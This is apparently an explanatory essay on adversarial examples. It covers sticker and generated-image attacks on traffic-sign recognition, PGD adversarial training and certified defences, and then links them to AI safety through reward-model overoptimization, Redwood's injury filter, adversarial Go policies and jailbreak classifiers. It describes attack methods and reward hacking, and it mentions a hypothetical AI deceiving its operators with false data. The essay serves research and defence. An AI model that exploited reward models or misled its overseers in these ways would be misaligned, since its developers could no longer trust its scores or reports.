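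### Stop signs and real cars

The best-known physical attack used black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, also optimized the perturbation over varied views, but combined synthetic changes with real photographs taken at different distances and angles. They used a mask to keep the perturbation within areas shaped like graffiti. Their classifier classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 stationary test positions and in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled while driving towards it at up to 20 miles per hour.

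These numbers come from testing a classifier on its own, not in a car. Eykholt and colleagues built the classifier themselves, had full access to its weights, and cropped the sign out of each image by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the average rate of "Speed Limit 45" answers fell to 70%. The training data may also have made the attack easier. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) found that models trained on LISA, the American traffic sign dataset used for this classifier, generally seemed more susceptible than others, perhaps because LISA is small.

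Lu's group tested the stickered signs on standard detectors and found that the signs did not fool them (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). Within months, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had built physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, although the objects needed large perturbations (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017).

Commercial cars were harder to fool. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sign-hiding attacks on four car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They had no access to the cars' software, so they relied on transfer from public models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign, source model and car, two worked every time and 28 had no effect, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers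 had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

One likely reason is that once the cars detect a sign, they keep it in memory until they have driven past. To hide a sign, an attack must succeed every time the car might detect it, but to create a fake sign it only has to succeed once. Suppose a car gets 20 independent chances to detect a sign. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time hides it all 20 times with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attack with only a 10% chance of producing a fake sign each time succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real video frames aren't independent, but the asymmetry remains.

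A later test fits this analysis. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design pictures that resemble logos or graffiti but that sign-recognition systems read as traffic signs. The pictures had an average success rate of 83.3% across their physical tests, and 97% on the commercial systems of two leading car brands. So attacks on real cars do work, at least when the aim is to make the car detect a sign that isn't there. However, these pictures aren't adversarial examples in the 2013 sense, because they weren't made by slightly changing a sign that the system read correctly.

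Some experimental driving systems now use vision-language models, which describe a scene in words and reason about it. *PhysPatch* (2025) shows a subtle patch that caused one such model, GPT-4o, to report a stop sign that wasn't there, and presents one successful real-world case. That case shows that such an attack can work, but it is little evidence of how often one would work on the road. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still calls the robustness of these systems to physical attacks "a major concern".

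### Training on one-step attacks

The obvious defence is adversarial training, which Erhan and his co-authors had already tried in 2013. FGSM made it much cheaper. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples:

½·J(θ, x, y) + ½·J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

θ is the network's weights. The gradient comes from the current weights, so the examples change as the network learns. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network and a better rule for when to stop training lowered it further, to an average of 0.78%.

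The defence fails once an attacker takes more than one step. Mądry and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. All three networks in the table have the same design, and the PGD attack takes 20 steps.

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
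| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples did better under FGSM than on clean images, which is suspicious. FGSM uses the correct label to compute a single perturbation per image, so a network can learn to recognize these perturbations and infer the label from them, an effect known as label leaking. The network can also learn a loss surface whose gradient at the original image points in a harmless direction, while dangerous perturbations remain elsewhere in the allowed range. PGD finds them because it recomputes the gradient after every step.

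### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues began with a definition of what a defence should achieve. If S is the set of allowed perturbations, such as all those with a max norm of at most ε, the goal is to find the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation δ that gives the highest loss L. The defender solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that make this worst loss small on average. If the worst loss on an image is small enough, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on that image, whatever method the attacker uses.

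Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so they approximated it with PGD. Starting from a random point within the allowed range, PGD repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. For the max norm, this just means resetting any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the edge of that range. On CIFAR-10, they trained with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8.

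PGD might still miss a much worse perturbation. To look for one, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, typically as far apart as random points in the allowed range, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. The results don't rule out an isolated perturbation with a far higher loss that gradient methods fail to find.

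Training also requires a way to reduce the worst-case loss. The natural method is to find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss on it. Changing the weights may change which perturbation is worst. But Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, shows that if the loss is smooth in the weights and there is a single worst perturbation, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that perturbation.

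Neural networks don't meet these conditions. Common components such as ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, put kinks in the loss, though training almost never lands exactly on one. PGD also finds only local maxima, so the argument applies at best to an attacker confined to a smaller region where the local maximum is the highest point.

The argument has another gap when several perturbations tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues state that stepping against the gradient at any one of them reduces the worst-case loss, but their proof shows only that stepping along the gradient increases it. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, and two perturbations give losses of θ and −θ. The worst-case loss is |θ|, and at θ = 0 a step in either direction raises it. Exact ties may be rare, but the restarts had found many separate perturbations with nearly equal losses. The better evidence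 for the method is that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

Robustness turned out to require larger networks. A robust classifier has to separate the whole box of allowed perturbations around each point, not just the points themselves, which may need a much more complicated boundary. Very small MNIST networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every digit, although the same designs could learn the task from clean images.

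Their best MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly. With ε = 0.3, it kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, which ran PGD for 100 steps from 20 starting points. Part of this success was specific to MNIST. The first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each compared single pixels with a threshold, which removes small changes from an image that is nearly all black or white. Thresholding does not work this way on colour photographs such as those in CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy was 45.8% and clean accuracy was 87.3%, down from 95.2% with ordinary training.

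### What lasted

Those scores date from 2017, and the method has lasted longer than most of its rivals. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, counts more than 30 published defences that he has broken, alone or with others. Many such defences block the attacker's gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Rounding the pixels, for instance, makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so a standard attack has no slope to follow. An adapted attack uses a smooth approximation of the rounding to compute the gradient, and often succeeds.

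The defence in Carlini's title was published at a leading security conference. Carlini reduced its accuracy to 0% by changing one line of the evaluation code. Two repairs followed, and he broke each by changing one more line. The paper presenting the defence contained warning signs. It reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%), a pattern much like that of the network that had overfitted to FGSM. It also claimed over 60% accuracy on MNIST with ε = 0.5. This is impossible because an attacker can then turn every digit into the same grey square, and no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives about 10%.

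Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, still describe adversarial training with PGD as the de facto standard. They say its main drawbacks are the extra computation and lower accuracy on clean images. With seven attack steps per weight update, it takes about eight times as many gradient computations as ordinary training. They reduced the computation by 8% to 25% by starting with a period of ordinary training.

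Robust accuracy has risen since 2017, largely through more data and computing power. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, using large networks and extra training images from a generative model. They predicted from their scaling laws that accuracy would improve slowly and plateau near 90%. They estimated that human accuracy would plateau at about the same level, because some perturbations within this limit change what the image shows.

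A high robust accuracy only means that the attacks people tried have failed. A certified defence proves, for a particular image, that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the network's answer. The Lipschitz bounds in the 2013 paper could have provided such a proof if they had been much smaller. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. A small change to the image can shift the vote shares only by a limited amount, so a clear enough majority guarantees that the answer stays the same, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

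The guarantees are narrow. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images against perturbations with an L2 norm below 0.5. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each colour value by about a third of one brightness step. A certificate does not cover changes outside its norm bound, and it guarantees only that the model's answer will stay the same, even if that answer is wrong.

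### Is a small norm the right test?

Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within a norm bound. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over, which is easier than computing a faint perturbation and also works on human drivers. The physical attacks support this objection, because eyeglass frames and stickers change a small part of the image by a large amount, and the fake signs have no original image to stay close to. Training a network to resist every change of up to 8/255 per pixel therefore doesn't guarantee that it will resist any of these attacks.

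The usual reply is that small perturbations are a minimal test. If a network changes its answer when the image looks the same to a person, there is little reason to trust it against an attacker with more freedom. The definition is also precise enough for outsiders to check a claim, which is how Carlini could tell from a graph that a result was impossible. He still accepts much of the objection, calling these "toy problems" that researchers haven't solved after a decade, while the systems people use present harder ones.

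The reply justifies using the test to find failures, but not treating a good score as evidence of security. Mądry and colleagues themselves called for broader definitions of similarity between images.

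## How did adversarial examples enter AI safety research?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five research problems for preventing accidents, meaning unintended harm from poorly designed AI systems: harmful side effects, reward hacking, oversight that is impractical to provide often, unsafe exploration, and distributional shift, which is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Adversarial examples are not one of the five, and the section on distributional shift doesn't mention them, even though it covers models that make confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

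"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses adversarial examples under reward hacking, which happens when an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't want. In the paper's running example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess closes its eyes. One cause the paper lists is "Abstract Rewards". Nobody can write a formula for an abstract goal, so a neural network may have to learn the reward from examples, and such networks "can be vulnerable to adversarial counterexamples". Amodei and colleagues cite two papers for this, the 2013 paper by Szegedy, Erhan and five others (reference 152) and the paper that introduced FGSM (reference 62). One possible remedy they list is "Counterexample Resistance", which means borrowing defences such as adversarial training. They expected this to help with only some kinds of reward hacking. A more robust network would not, for example,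 stop the robot from closing its eyes.

The paper lists deliberate attacks under security, a related field outside its main subject, and cites work on attacks that use adversarial examples. The acknowledgements name three of Erhan's co-authors (Sutskever, Zaremba and Goodfellow) but not Erhan.

### Searching for a reward model's mistakes

The link between adversarial examples and reward hacking is clearest in the mathematics. An attacker searches for the perturbation that maximizes a classifier's loss, and training against a reward model is a similar search for outputs that maximize the model's score.

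A reward model is a learned model that scores an AI system's behaviour. For language models, researchers usually train one on pairs of answers for which people have marked the better answer. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. If π is the language model, p a prompt, a the answer and R the reward model's score, training looks for

max over π of E[R(p, a)]

In both cases an optimizer searches for inputs that push a learned function's output as far as possible in one direction. The function may be accurate on typical inputs, but the search isn't limited to them. If R badly overrates some unusual kind of answer, random sampling may never produce an example, but training will tend to find one because such answers score well.

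In practice, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model π₀, and maximize

E[R(p, a)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved. Developers penalize this divergence to keep the language model near the kind of answer that the reward model can score reliably, much as the 2013 attack penalized the size of the perturbation to keep the change too faint to notice.

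The analogy between adversarial examples and reward hacking has limits. In reward hacking, nobody wants the reward model to fail. The language model is only trained to raise its score, and at first a higher score usually does mean a better answer. Its answers also don't have to stay within a small distance ε of an original, as adversarial images do. A slight change to an image doesn't change its correct label, so anyone can tell when the classifier is wrong. But a language model may write a completely different answer, and then someone has to judge whether it deserves its score. This makes reward hacking harder to measure than robust accuracy.

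In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The simplest way to optimize against a small model is to generate n answers and keep the one it scores highest. As n grew, the small model's score for the chosen answer kept rising, but the gold model's score rose and then fell.

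Results for single questions are noisier than the average but easier to picture. Given 10 answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". Given 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado. The reward model's score for its pick rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold model's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Given 30,000 answers, the reward model picked a sentence about potholes. The gold model scored that sentence at 0.55, higher than "A sponge", so the gold model is imperfect too.

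Averaged over many questions, the gold score closely followed

R_gold(d) = d·(α − β·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β (a different β from the penalty's) depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β. For this method the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 at n = 1,000 and 3.2 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000 well. Larger reward models and more labelled pairs gave better gold scores. In reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights to raise its score, the gold score also rose and then fell. There, adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

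Random errors in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Choosing the highest score then selects partly for noise, and the share of any gain that is real is

Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(noise))

If the variances are equal, half of each gain is real, so the true score rises more slowly but never falls. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The 2013 experiments showed a similar contrast for images, where random noise did far less harm than changes found by a search.

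*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes overoptimization as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues cite the 2013 paper and call adversarial robustness a closely related field. But they did not expect their language models to be able to actively manipulate a reward model, and warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

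### A heading of its own

While the reward-model problem was still largely theoretical, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017), divided safety problems into specification and robustness, and counted robustness to adversaries as a robustness problem. In 2018 Ortega and colleagues, also at DeepMind, proposed three headings, which were specification, robustness and assurance. ICLR's 2019 *Safe Machine Learning* workshop adopted them. It described specification as defining a system's purpose, robustness as designing it to withstand perturbations, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling what it does. CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, used the same headings.

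This gave robustness a clear place in safety research, but it also separated reward hacking from "worst-case robustness", two topics that *Concrete Problems* had joined. The workshop put the first under specification and the second under robustness, so researchers could easily study either one without the other.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt (2021) again treated adversarial robustness as part of AI safety. Schulman and Steinhardt had both worked on *Concrete Problems*. The four researchers gave adversarial robustness its own part of their agenda and warned, much as Gilmer and colleagues had, against focusing too heavily on small-norm perturbations. They also discussed it under alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the right objectives. If a neural network defines the objective, a system that maximizes it has an incentive to exploit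 the network's errors, so they wanted researchers to make learned reward functions adversarially robust and test them regularly for loopholes.

### Training a filter to miss nothing

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, tested whether adversarial training could prevent rare but catastrophic failures. Paul Christiano, another co-author of *Concrete Problems*, had proposed the project. The researchers built a system that continued short stories, and they counted a continuation as a catastrophe if a character was injured in it. A language model proposed a sentence, and a separate classifier rejected it if the estimated chance of an injury was above a threshold.

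The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, then ran three rounds of attacks and retrained after each. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, which added 1,492 training examples. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased such examples to produce 12,514 more. In the last, contractors added 4,904 using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The tool used the classifier's gradient to find those words, much as the 2013 attack had used gradients to alter pixels. Unlike that attack, the tool didn't limit how much the text could change, so people had to label every example.

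Adversarial training doubled the time that contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Performance on ordinary text didn't change, with the first and last classifiers each missing 2 of 2,447 injuries. The classifiers also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but this mattered little because the language model could generate another, and raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

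The team had originally aimed to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced text describing an injury. In September 2022 Ziegler wrote in Redwood Research's follow-up that they "fell well short of that target". One researcher had taken about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. Most of the contractors' examples had been borderline cases, so the classifier had been trained on few as blatant as this. Ziegler also suspected that much of the measured gain came from learning to recognize signs of the contractors' attacks. Networks trained on FGSM examples had looked robust for a similar reason.

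### Superhuman Go programs

A more capable model than the small story classifier would presumably have understood more of the injuries, but experiments with the board game Go show that capability alone doesn't remove such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, a leading Go program, and won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. The adversaries don't play Go well, but win by luring KataGo into serious blunders.

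These are not adversarial examples in the 2013 sense, because the adversary plays ordinary moves instead of slightly altering an existing position. But the attack did transfer to other superhuman programs, which it beat without further training. Human experts could also learn the strategy and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help. The weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack.

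In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences. They trained the program on hand-constructed positions, ran repeated rounds of adversarial training, and changed the network's architecture. Some of the defended programs resisted the known attacks, but none withstood adversaries newly trained against them. Most of the effective new attacks belonged to the same broad class as the old ones, so the defences had taught the programs to handle particular examples without fixing the underlying weakness. Go should be a favourable case for defenders, since its rules are fixed and the programs are already extremely strong.

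### Defences for language models

*Concrete Problems* had also suggested a more active defence for reward functions, in which an agent searches for behaviour that scores highly but a person would rate as poor. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) put a version of this into practice by training a language model to write answers that the target reward model scored above average but a different reward model scored very low. For three leading reward models, human judges confirmed that the target had scored the worse answer higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. These failures hardly transferred between the reward models, whereas adversarial images often transfer between networks.

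The researchers then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as examples of bad answers. After two rounds, their adversary no longer succeeded. A language model trained with the improved reward model kept getting better for two to three times as many steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model. In a test with a simulated gold score, however, its best performance was only slightly higher, and the whole process took about three times as much computing. The improved reward model was also tested against the same kind of adversary used in training, and the Go results suggest that a different search might still succeed.

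Other defences protect a deployed language model from its users. Zaremba, one of Erhan's 2013 co-authors, led an OpenAI study of whether extra reasoning time makes models more robust to attack (*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). As the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini used more computation on each answer, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero. This improvement had important exceptions, but it came without adversarial training for the tasks tested.

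Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic developed classifiers that check a language model's inputs and outputs, much as Redwood's filter checked stories (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). In an automated test, the classifiers reduced the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Many defences still fail against attacks adapted to them.

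### Does any of this bear on catastrophic risk?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that adversarial robustness matters for AI safety. When one system optimizes hard against another, the second system's average accuracy offers little protection, because the optimization favors inputs that cause errors. This happens even if the optimizer isn't malicious and doesn't represent the errors as errors. The reward-model experiments support this argument, and the Go results suggest that a system can be far better than any human on average and still have a weakness that a search will find.

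The best counterargument is in Ziegler's follow-up, although it concerns the story classifier and not images. A classifier that misses an injury may lack the capability to understand the text, and even a model trying its best could make the same mistake. The catastrophes that worry Ziegler most require great skill, such as an AI system hacking into its own data centre and feeding its operators false data. A system is unlikely to do that by accident, and avoiding it should be "easy", because systems "just need to not do it". By this reasoning, a network's mistaking a bus for an ostrich is weak evidence about whether a capable system would try to disempower people. Ziegler still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches to high-stakes safety, but wanted to apply it to failures that require competence.

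These arguments are mostly about different parts of an AI system. Ziegler's applies to the model that acts, which can avoid causing a catastrophe that requires skill by not attempting it. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with models that judge, such as reward models. A reward model has to score whatever the acting model produces, and if it overrates a harmful plan, training may teach the acting model to carry out that plan competently. Filtering is easier when the filter can reject anything doubtful without losing much usefulness, as Redwood's could, but refusing a quarter of all harmless requests would make most products useless.

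Neither side needs the limit on small changes, and some direct evidence suggests that this limit excludes most of the attacks that matter for reward models. Bukharin and colleagues also tried a standard attack that makes small changes to an answer's wording, which is probably the closest text equivalent of a faint perturbation. Human judges confirmed only 13% to 20% of its attacks on the three reward models, compared with 79% to 100% for the adversary that could write anything.
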